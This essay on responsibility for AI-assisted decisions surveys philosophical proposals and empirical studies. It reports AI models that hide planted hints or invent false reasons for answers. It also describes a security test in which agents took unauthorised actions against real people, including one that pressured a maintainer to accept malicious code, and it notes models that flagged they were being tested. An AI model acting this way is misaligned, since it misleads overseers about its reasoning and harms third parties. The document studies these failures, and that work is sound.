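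Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible in the sense of deserving blame. In their example, Herbert is a personnel manager whose company's AI system ranks April, a Black applicant, last because of her race and sex. First, if Herbert could be blamed for the decision, he would have a motive to take more care. Second, justice seems to require a person whom April can blame. They contrast her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster that nobody caused. Many people helped to set up and use the system that wronged April.

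The first reason is practical, and a company could create the same motive in other ways, such as checking a sample of Herbert's decisions. The second shows that April has claims on the people who built and used the system, while Berta has no such claims on anyone. April can ask them for an explanation and expect them to fix the system. But her wish to blame someone doesn't make anyone guilty. If everyone involved acted well, blaming Herbert would add a second injustice. Baum and colleagues accept that an explanation would help, but think a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone for it.

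### The person who makes the decision

When an AI system only gives advice, a person makes the final decision and can answer for it, which seems to avoid Matthias's problem. Baum and colleagues agree that serious decisions often need such a "human in the loop", but they doubt that people further from the decision can always take the responsibility. So many people may have contributed to a bad result that nobody can tell whose fault it was, or none of them may have been able to foresee it. The developers may also have built the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong.

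But leaving the decision to a person isn't enough, because responsibility also requires that the person be in a position to know what they are doing. The same act can be described in several ways. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he doesn't know that he is discriminating against her, because the system is accredited and he has good reason to trust it. According to Baum and colleagues, he is therefore not responsible for the discrimination.

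To be responsible for it, Herbert needs access to the reasons behind the recommendation. If an explanation mentions April's race, he can see that following the recommendation would be discrimination. If it mentions her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black and check how the system ranked similar candidates. Baum and colleagues allow some exceptions. If driverless cars became much safer than human drivers, and emergencies left no time to hand over control, it might be right to accept a responsibility gap.

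### When the person and the system disagree

The need for reasons is clearest in a second version of the story. Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three because she has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Baum and colleagues think either choice would be arbitrary because Herbert can't tell which explanation is right. He may wrong April by following the system or harm the company by overruling it.

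They conclude that unexplained advice is either pointless or harmful to responsibility. If Herbert agrees with the system, he would have made the same choice anyway. If he disagrees with it and his own reasons aren't conclusive, he can't responsibly choose between the two views.

This underrates agreement. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two diagnoses and is right 80% of the time, and that the doctor's errors and the system's are independent:

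| Accuracy of the system | Chance that a shared diagnosis is right | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |

Even the less accurate system is useful, because its agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right from 80% to 94%. If they disagree, the doctor has no more reason to trust the system than their own judgment, which is Herbert's situation. In a disagreement with the more accurate system, its record gives the doctor a reason to side with it. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a good record can help, but reply that the two records may be equally good and that a record is hard to establish in tasks like hiring. Nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Doctors more often learn whether a diagnosis was right, so the problem is less severe in medicine.

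A person who doesn't know which option is better can still be responsible for the choice. Doctors sometimes have to choose between treatments when the evidence favours neither. They can explain their choice, and they have done nothing wrong if it turns out badly. Baum and colleagues' argument is stronger where a wrong may stay hidden, as when Herbert discriminates and has no way to find out.

They also say that a useful explanation should give the system's reasons, how strong those reasons are and what weakens or cancels them. A doctor needs this detail because she might disagree with the system about a fact, such as whether a patient's ankles are swollen, or about what that fact supports. Swollen ankles are usually evidence of heart failure, but much weaker evidence if the patient takes a blood-pressure drug that makes ankles swell. It isn't enough to say what would have changed the recommendation.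 In one example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe counted against her or just cancelled the credit for her degree.

*I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel 2022) proposes norms for disagreements between doctors and diagnostic AI systems. If the doctor copied the patient's history wrongly or the system misread an image, the remedy is to correct the error. A disagreement is meaningful only when both views are reasonable and the doctor can understand how the system reached its view. The doctor then decides, and has a "prerogative to be wrong". But the doctor must have reasons for rejecting a reasonable diagnosis from the system, as with a colleague's second opinion.

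This keeps a responsible person in charge, but it would not have helped the man with heart failure, because his doctor agreed with the system. Kempt and colleagues say that a doctor who agrees with a system that turns out to be wrong remains responsible but may deserve less blame. Doctors would then have to justify rejecting advice, while accepting it would give them some protection. Kempt and colleagues themselves worry that doctors will wait for the system's diagnosis and adjust their own to match. Requiring doctors to reach their own diagnosis first would help, but they should also have to give reasons whether they accept or reject the advice. Experiments can show how far people defer to advice.

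### Are human experts any clearer?

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that people shouldn't demand more transparency from AI than from human experts. The argument is about trust in science that uses AI, but it also applies to advice. A neuroradiologist who has diagnosed Alzheimer's disease can point to protein deposits on the brain scan, describe her training on thousands of other scans and cite her record. Her colleagues can have good reason to trust her even though she can't observe everything in her mind that led to the diagnosis and something irrelevant may have influenced her.

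Developers can offer similar support for an opaque system. They can highlight the parts of an image that most affected its output, describe its training and report its accuracy. They can also check the highlighting, for example by covering those parts and seeing whether performance drops. Peters admits these methods may still need much improvement, but thinks several of them together can justify trust.

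This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doctors must know everything that caused a recommendation, but Baum and colleagues require less. They say that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify complicated processes, and that an explanation of a system need only be accurate enough to settle the disagreement. Peters's comparison also doesn't close the testimony gap, because the neuroradiologist has a duty to defend her diagnosis and the system doesn't.

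### Whose values does the decision express?

A doctor could know a system's reasons and its record and still make a decision that is not fully their own. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool relies on values that strongly influence a decision but that the decision-maker has not endorsed.

Zeiser's example is a recruiter called Susan. If she read every application herself, her choice would show what she values in a candidate. She cares about diversity but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. Instead she uses software that ranks the applicants, and she doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking, her choice reflects priorities she never adopted, even if the ranking contains no error. It also isn't enough for the software to happen to share her priorities, because she would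 be agreeing with it by accident.

A system that learns from past decisions may reflect values that nobody holds, not even its designers. Zeiser discusses a neural network that predicts which treatments doctors would give breast-cancer patients, so that other doctors can read its predictions as recommendations. Suppose half the doctors in its data always gave a certain kind of patient a treatment and the other half never did. The network would score the treatment at 50%, which looks like a judgement that the case is finely balanced, although none of the doctors thought so.

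Zeiser argues that even systems that only describe depend on values. If a system reports that a mole may be cancerous, the doctor and patient still have to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But the developers have already decided what to measure, whose data to collect and which errors to tolerate. Commercial software for classifying gender from photographs made the most errors on the faces of darker-skinned women, largely because the training data represented them badly. To improve the data, developers have to decide which differences between people it should reflect, and there is no neutral way to decide that. A doctor who wants strong evidence before calling a mole harmless may be relying on a system whose designers required less.

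Zeiser suggests letting users see and endorse a system's values, letting them adjust those values, or limiting the system to description, though the last only reduces the problem. Ownership of value judgements also comes in degrees, and doctors already rely on scientific studies that contain other people's value judgements. Zeiser doesn't claim that every attributability gap does harm. In medicine, a treatment's fit with the patient's values often matters more than its fit with the doctor's. A hospital committee could also set a system's priorities and defend them in public. A doctor who followed them would express the committee's values, but patients would know whom to ask about them.

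### When reasons don't settle the choice

Even a complete list of reasons may not show that one option is best. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, considers choices in which neither option is better, yet the two aren't equally good. An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

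Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, when the reasons support either choice. The doctor asks why, and the system's explanation is A's age. That is a reason to choose A, but other reasons favour B, so it doesn't explain why A should come first. Kozlovski thinks such an explanation may be enough to show that the decision didn't rest on a bad reason, such as A's race. The doctor still can't use it to justify choosing A over B. And because either choice would be reasonable, the doctor may see no grounds to object and accept the system's recommendation.

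A doctor who decided alone couldn't prove that A was the better choice either. But Kozlovski describes a theory from the philosopher Ruth Chang that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can create a reason for one option by committing themselves to it. On this theory, choosing the clarinet is part of becoming a musician. If the theory is right, a system that always recommends an option takes away choices in which people would have expressed who they are. Designers could have the system report when the reasons don't settle a choice, but Kozlovski warns that it might then be of little use if such cases are common.

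This problem affects treatment more than diagnosis. There is a correct answer to whether the breathless man has heart failure, even if nobody knows it, but there may be no correct answer to whether a very frail patient should have a risky operation.

### Is delegation to machines always imperfect?

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe an ideal in which a machine serves a person's goals exactly as the person intends, and the person fully understands how relying on the machine affects their own beliefs. In that case, the person remains completely responsible for what the machine does.

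Loi and Spielkamp say that this rarely happens, for three reasons. Responsibility may be spread across an organisation, as when managers press a poorly trained employee to rate every applicant with software that doesn't suit every job. The machine may serve someone else's goals, as when a woman joins a social network because all her friends use it, though its designers want to keep her looking at the screen and she would rather be out with her friends. Or people may not understand what they have accepted. In one example, a man unknowingly joins an experiment in which a dating app gives him the worst match it can find. The match succeeds because his idea of the perfect partner was wrong, so he gets what he wanted without controlling how he got it.

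If delegation to machines is always imperfect because no user understands a complex system completely, then delegation to colleagues is always imperfect too. Loi and Spielkamp accept that many arrangements without computers raise the same problems. Their examples don't show that responsibility disappears, because the employee still chose to use the software, and the managers are responsible for the poor training and the pressure. Loi and Spielkamp worry that a rejected applicant might be entitled to an explanation from the employee but not from those managers or from the company that made the software.

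### What is missing in the pneumonia case

The man with heart failure can probably blame the doctor, who relied on the system's rationale without checking the man's notes. If the hospital left its doctors no time to read notes, its managers share the blame or deserve most of it. If the notes had contained no sign of heart failure and everyone had acted carefully, nobody would be to blame, because nobody would have done anything wrong.

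Nobody can justify the diagnosis, because the full evidence pointed the other way. That would be equally true if a doctor had made it without software. With the system involved, there may also be nobody who can explain why the rationale left out the ankles. A doctor who had overlooked them might say, "I stopped reading once I saw the shadow", and could then change that habit.

The value judgement behind the prescription may also have no owner. Whether a 78% chance of pneumonia is high enough to prescribe antibiotics depends on how bad each possible error would be. If *p* is the probability of pneumonia, *M* the harm of leaving pneumonia untreated and *T* the harm of treating someone for pneumonia who doesn't have it, treatment is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *T*. The probability therefore has to exceed *T* / (*T* + *M*):

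| Harm of treating wrongly | Treat if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the harm of leaving pneumonia untreated | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| Four times as great | 80% |

Treating this man for the wrong disease could be very harmful, because it would delay treatment for his heart. At a 78% probability of pneumonia, the system's recommendation makes sense only if treating him for pneumonia he doesn't have would be less than about three and a half times as bad as leaving real pneumonia untreated. The hospital may have discussed this and chosen a figure, or the doctor may have thought about it. If the system only learned from past prescriptions, nobody may ever have made the judgement.

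### Securing responsibility in advance

A hospital could settle some of these questions before it uses the system on patients. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI agents, which take so many small actions that nobody can check each one. Kevin Baum also co-wrote the paper about Herbert.

In their main example, an agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. Before it starts, she writes a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She might find that the agent had a good reason each time it declined a meeting, but that over a week most of the people it turned away were students. She would learn that she cares more about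 supervising students than her agenda implied.

If the agent does harm that her role required her to guard against, she must answer for it even if she made no mistake. Baum, Kiener and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply that the agent had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harm of that kind. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the software failed to follow a good agenda, its provider must answer too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

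This goes further than Kiener's earlier proposal, in which people usually became answerable only if they chose to. It would also help with the value judgement. The hospital could write down the probability above which the system should recommend antibiotics, and require the system to refer any breathless patient who has had a heart attack to a doctor instead of making a recommendation. Patients could then challenge these choices.

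The proposal covers only agents that work for one person. Baum, Kiener and colleagues say it would need further work where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge, and a hospital involves both. They also warn that agendas and inspections can turn into paperwork that gives an illusion of control. They think nobody should deploy a system for high-risk work if it can't meet their requirements.

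Strict answerability also guarantees only that someone owes an answer. If the group leader can't reconstruct what the agent took into account, a student who lost her supervision is still entitled to an answer, but she may get only an apology. Inspection has a similar limit, because it relies on logs and the system's own justifications. Suppose the hospital's system justified a diagnosis by citing a shadow on the lung when it had relied on the ward's printed label. The hospital might then rewrite its rules about shadows, and the system would keep misdiagnosing patients from that ward.

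## Evidence on whether AI systems act on the reasons they give

Covering the label and running the system on the same X-ray again would reveal this fault. Researchers test language models similarly, but they add a clue to a question and check whether the model's stated reasons include it.

Several positions depend on the results of such tests and on how models respond to criticism. A system that drops any claim as soon as someone questions it hardly stands by its claims.

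### Clues planted in the question

The best-known test comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favoured one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) gives their main figures: Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

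Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The kind of hint also made a difference:

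| What the hint said about the answer | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes it | 53.9% |
| The question's data label lists it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The two hints at the top of the table should concern hospitals most. Patients' notes often contain an earlier diagnosis or a consultant's opinion, and these influences appeared least often in the models' explanations.

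Doctors may also see less of the reasoning than Young did, because users normally read only the final answer. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. That may be true, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword search can't show whether the hint was hidden or just left out.

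The percentages are unreliable because they depend on another model's judgment of whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, although Young's hints were also more explicit. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, describes a rerun with thirty models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The rerun also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. An older Claude model found much less acknowledgement than a newer one did in the same transcripts, and its result was close to Anthropic's original number. Comparisons between models or hints within one study are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

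Every Claude model in the rerun still followed such hints, though less often than the older ones had. This corrects a claim in Anthropic's documentation that its newer models had more or less stopped using them. All thirty models were also more likely to mention wrong hints than correct ones. Part of that difference is harmless, since a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right the next time without using the hint. Excluding such questions reduced the median gap from 34 percentage points to 19. The newest GPT models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI publishes only a summary of their reasoning, and the full text might mention the hints more often.

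These results bear most directly on the worry about "reasoning zombies", systems whose outward reasoning has no valid process behind it. They confirm that worry for a substantial minority of the answers that hints had changed, and for well over half in some models, but they don't support the claim that written reasoning is always for show. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. On other tasks, a model may reach its answer early and then keep writing "performative" reasoning. So a doctor probably has better grounds to trust the written steps in a difficult case than in an easy one, where the system could have reached its answer without them.

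### Reasons planted in the reasoning

Anthropic's method detects when reasoning omits an influence, but not whether the reasoning affects the answer. To test this, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models. They asked the models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without the insertions, the models included the expected item, in this case Albert Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The inserted sentence was an instruction to leave Einstein out, with either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans).

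With the grotesque reason in place, the expected item appeared in only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from two Qwen models. So the written reasoning did affect the answers. Keshet, who holds that reasons don't guide what language models do, could reply that any text in that position would affect the words that follow. That is a fair reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the reasoning is only a story the model adds afterwards.

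Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. The table shows how often they gave the inserted reason:

| Model | Grotesque reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Otherwise the models mostly made up a reason, such as a wish to cover different fields of science. In one of the rare honest replies, the model described an irrational instruction in its private reasoning, so it could evidently still read the instruction. Hao and colleagues also found that patterns of internal activity associated with deception were strong while the models invented explanations.

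The models may have disowned the sentence because they had never really written it, just as a person who found "I hate humans" in their own notes might deny having meant it. But a model that acted on such a sentence was not telling the truth when it said it had left Einstein out for the sake of variety. If a reasoner must own its conclusions, this is one of the more damaging results for the claim that AI systems can bear a reasoner's responsibility, because the models acted on one reason, could sometimes see that they had, and defended the conclusion with another.

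### Explanations that help people predict

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't list every influence. Suppose a system flags possible heart disease and gives the patient's age as the decisive factor. A doctor who believes this should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

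They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked for a judgement and an explanation. One task was to decide whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a similar person, whose description differed in at most two features. They made one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after seeing it. Mayne and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

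(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations from all 18 models therefore contained some true information about how the models decide, but even with the best ones, about two-thirds of the errors remained.

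Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

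This supports the view that the people who deploy a system can answer for it, because a doctor who reads its explanations learns something about what it will do. It also gives some support to List's idea that a machine could be "conversable". But GPT-5.2's principle is a reason for caution, because someone could have argued with the model at length about active and passive harm without changing whatever made it swerve.

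Experiments can find such causes more reliably than questioning the system can. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to look for odd behaviour in others and to investigate it by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, answering that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested the limits of a range. After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error once in 30 attempts. Each such investigation costs a dollar or two.

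Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the models had "privileged access", or information about themselves that an outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. The two results may be compatible. A model applies the same habits when explaining an answer as when producing one, which could make its explanation more informative without introspection. That advantage could disappear once an outsider has enough experimental data about those habits.

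If Karvonen and colleagues are right, the hospital shouldn't rely on asking the system about the ward's label. Its staff could test whether the label affects the system's output, and then they would be the ones able to answer the family.

### How well people know their own reasons

People often fail the same kind of test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments, published by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. In one, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the right, but nobody mentioned its position when asked why. The wider research on people's knowledge of their own minds has had largely negative results, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026).

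An occasional false report of its reasons can't disqualify a system from being a reasoner, because the same standard would disqualify every doctor. Young did not test people, and we don't know whether students who took a professor's hint would admit it more than 54% of the time.

A doctor who says "the shadow looked like infection" may be wrong about what caused the diagnosis but has still offered a justification that colleagues can challenge. If they show that the shadow is weak evidence, they expect the doctor to give it less weight in future, whatever caused the first diagnosis. A false report does the most harm when such criticism changes the stated reason but not the behaviour. Colleagues can watch for this in a doctor over the years, but a hospital has to test a model for it.

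### Reports on weights and internal states

Some researchers ask models to describe their own internal processes. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o new preferences and then asked it to describe them. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. The options differed on five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100. To score an option, they multiplied each feature's value by its weight and added the results. With only two features, a flat that scores 0.9 for area (weight 60) and 0.8 for height (weight −20) gets 54 − 16 = 38 points.

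Plunkett and colleagues trained the model to imitate each character using 50 of that character's choices, without showing it the weights. They then inferred from its new choices the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. The stated and inferred weights had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which lacked the new preferences, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. After the model was trained on correct reports for half the characters, the correlation for the other half reached 0.74.

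If developers can train a system to report how much weight it gives a cough relative to swollen ankles, a hospital doctor could object to the weights themselves. But GPT-4o is an old model, the preferences were artificially simple, and a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation in the weights unexplained.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test of something closer to introspection. An Anthropic researcher recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one related to loudness or shouting, before its own words could have given it a clue. Under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 identified injected thoughts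 in this way about 20% of the time, and the paper calls the ability "highly unreliable".

In a further experiment, the researcher made it look as if the model had answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread". When asked, the model described the word as an accident. But if the researcher had also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, it described the word as intended. The models evidently have some way of telling their own outputs from words that someone else has inserted, although a researcher can fool it. This counts against Keshet's view that transformers can't treat what they do as their own, but it still falls far short of being committed to the word as a speaker is to a claim.

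Singh and colleagues think others have read too much into results of this kind. In the experiment with injected thoughts, a model could succeed by detecting only that something was unusual, so they added a condition in which ordinary text in the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody directly altered its internal activity. Four openly available models often reported an injection anyway, even when instructed to tell the two apart.

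They also looked at a test where a model had to say whether its stored knowledge ("the capital of France is Paris") or a false claim in the prompt ("Rome") had dominated its internal processing. Llama 3-70B classified its stored knowledge into the correct one of three groups 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was correct 50% of the time, so the model didn't need to examine its internal processing to get its score.

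More recent work partly answers this criticism. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers changed models' internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and the models' reports changed with the states. This supports a causal link between the states and the reports, though the evidence that models represent their own states as states is still indirect. The evidence overall is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a study in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

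For the hospital, the accuracy of the system's explanations matters more than how it produces them. A doctor who asks why the system favoured pneumonia wants to check the diagnosis, and an accurate explanation would help whether it came from introspection or from stored knowledge of the system's habits. An ability that fails four times out of five under favourable conditions is a poor way to check a diagnosis.

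### Pressure and evidence

A reasoner has to correct the conclusions that fail and keep the rest. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a test of both. A model answers a question and then receives a message that either only applies pressure, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", or supplies evidence, such as a reference note on the subject. The model can fail by giving in to the pressure or by ignoring the evidence.

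Testing only whether a model withstands pressure, or only whether it responds to evidence against its answer, is misleading, because a model could pass the first test by never changing its answer and the second by always changing it. Most research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, has counted how often models abandon correct answers. Training that makes a model more stubborn can also make it worse at learning from evidence.

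Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, explain why sycophancy is hard to separate from updating on evidence. They found that models revise their answers more when a claim appears to have better support, as a good reasoner would. But the models also give too much weight to assertions, even when there is no user to please. The parts of the network that produce this deference also help the model use new information in general. These findings suggest that the model responds to evidence but overestimates how much a bare assertion is worth, and they count against the common view that sycophancy is only approval-seeking.

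An assertion made without reasons is sometimes evidence. Suppose a system is 80% sure of pneumonia and a doctor says "I doubt it" without explaining why. If this doctor objects to 60% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones, the probability of pneumonia falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or 57%. The system should keep its diagnosis but express less confidence. If the doctor questions every diagnosis, the probability should stay at 80%. So a model that wavers when challenged isn't always irrational, but it should seldom abandon a well-supported answer because of a question that anyone might have asked.

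Models often abandon such answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that uninformative challenges to short factual answers made models give up correct ones but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the effect depended on how much the model could write before it gave its new answer. With room to reason, a model could use even an uninformative challenge as a prompt to check its work and correct itself. The results may differ partly because of the questions, since rethinking can expose a faulty calculation but can't supply a date that the model never learned.

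People also challenge claims with arguments, some of them bad. *Who Flips?* (2026) studies how a model responds to a written argument for a wrong answer, whether the argument comes from itself or from another model. It treats a model's willingness to write such an argument as separate from its ability to resist the argument later. This distinction is useful for thinking about commitments, because a barrister can argue a case without believing it but should not come to believe it just by rereading the speech.

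Muhammad tested Claude Sonnet by asking whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated the answer as a set of commitments. One probe made the model restate its position in more moral terms, and another told it to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. Muhammad found that the model could discuss revising its position without clearly acknowledging the commitments it had withdrawn. One conversation proves little, and Muhammad concludes only that explanations like the model's aren't yet unambiguous moves in the exchange of reasons.

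On Fleig-Goldstein's account, these studies measure how strongly a model is committed to truth, much as GPT-4's refusal to accept that 3 + 3 is 7 did. By that standard, models have a real commitment that fairly weak pressure can overcome and time to think strengthens. The results don't count against Fenoglio's view, which holds that no pattern of revision could give a model the standing to make a commitment. They are harder to reconcile with Keshet's claim that transformers don't respond to reasons, because a system that gives more weight to better-supported claims does at least part of what responding to reasons requires.

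### Asserting what one doesn't know

Someone who makes a claim without being able to support it isn't entitled to it, in Brandom's terms, and should have said "I don't know." Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models do say this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields that include law, health and engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct:

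wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate therefore shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how many of its answers are false. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. At the high end, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), also from Artificial Analysis, gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

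A very knowledgeable model can have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

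Models have become more reliable overall. When Artificial Analysis introduced the *AA-Omniscience* test in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

Babushkina distinguishes sincere mistakes from bullshitting. A model that guesses on more than half the questions it can't answer looks rather like a bullshitter, though a student who guesses in an exam may care about the truth and simply want the marks. Everyone expects guesses in an exam, whereas a doctor who reads "pneumonia" in the system's output takes it as a claim. Before blaming the system for that claim, we would want to know whether it had any sign that it was guessing, and we can't tell that from how often it guesses.

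The gap between 4% and 59% shows that confident guessing isn't inherent to language models. Developers can evidently influence it, so anyone who thinks responsibility stays with people can ask the developers why they released a model that guesses as often as it does.

### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

The studies so far compare what models say with the answers they give, but a case from July 2026 involves their actions. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, some AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. The technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports 19 instances of unauthorised action across 122 attempts at two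 challenges. In the most serious, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

At first it was unclear how far the model had realised that it was dealing with real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes AISI's later replays of the scenario. When AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. Yet the model attacked in the replays, and telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

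On Fleig-Goldstein's account, the model's indifference to the extra information suggests that it lacked a commitment to avoiding harm, since a person with even a weak commitment would probably hesitate more on learning that the victim was real. The attacks alone don't prove this, because committed agents also violate norms. Reasons-responsiveness requires both recognising a reason and acting on it, and here the model often recognised the reason without acting on it.

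The case also supports Fleig-Goldstein's preference for testing a system's commitments rather than asking about them. But a system may behave differently if it detects the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the replays can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real targets.

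## Evidence on whether people using AI advice still judge for themselves

If a hospital can't fully trust a system's account of its own reasons, it needs doctors who notice when the advice is wrong. The view that people carry all the responsibility also depends on having such doctors. A doctor who only passes on a recommendation has made one judgement that others can criticise, that the system was good enough to follow.

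### How much the person adds to the decision

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure what a person contributes. If X is the person's action and Y is the system's advice, the person's share of responsibility is

Resp(X) = H(X/Y) / H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the person's action before seeing the advice, and H(X/Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. To calculate entropy, one multiplies the probability of each possible action by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds the results and reverses the sign. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1.

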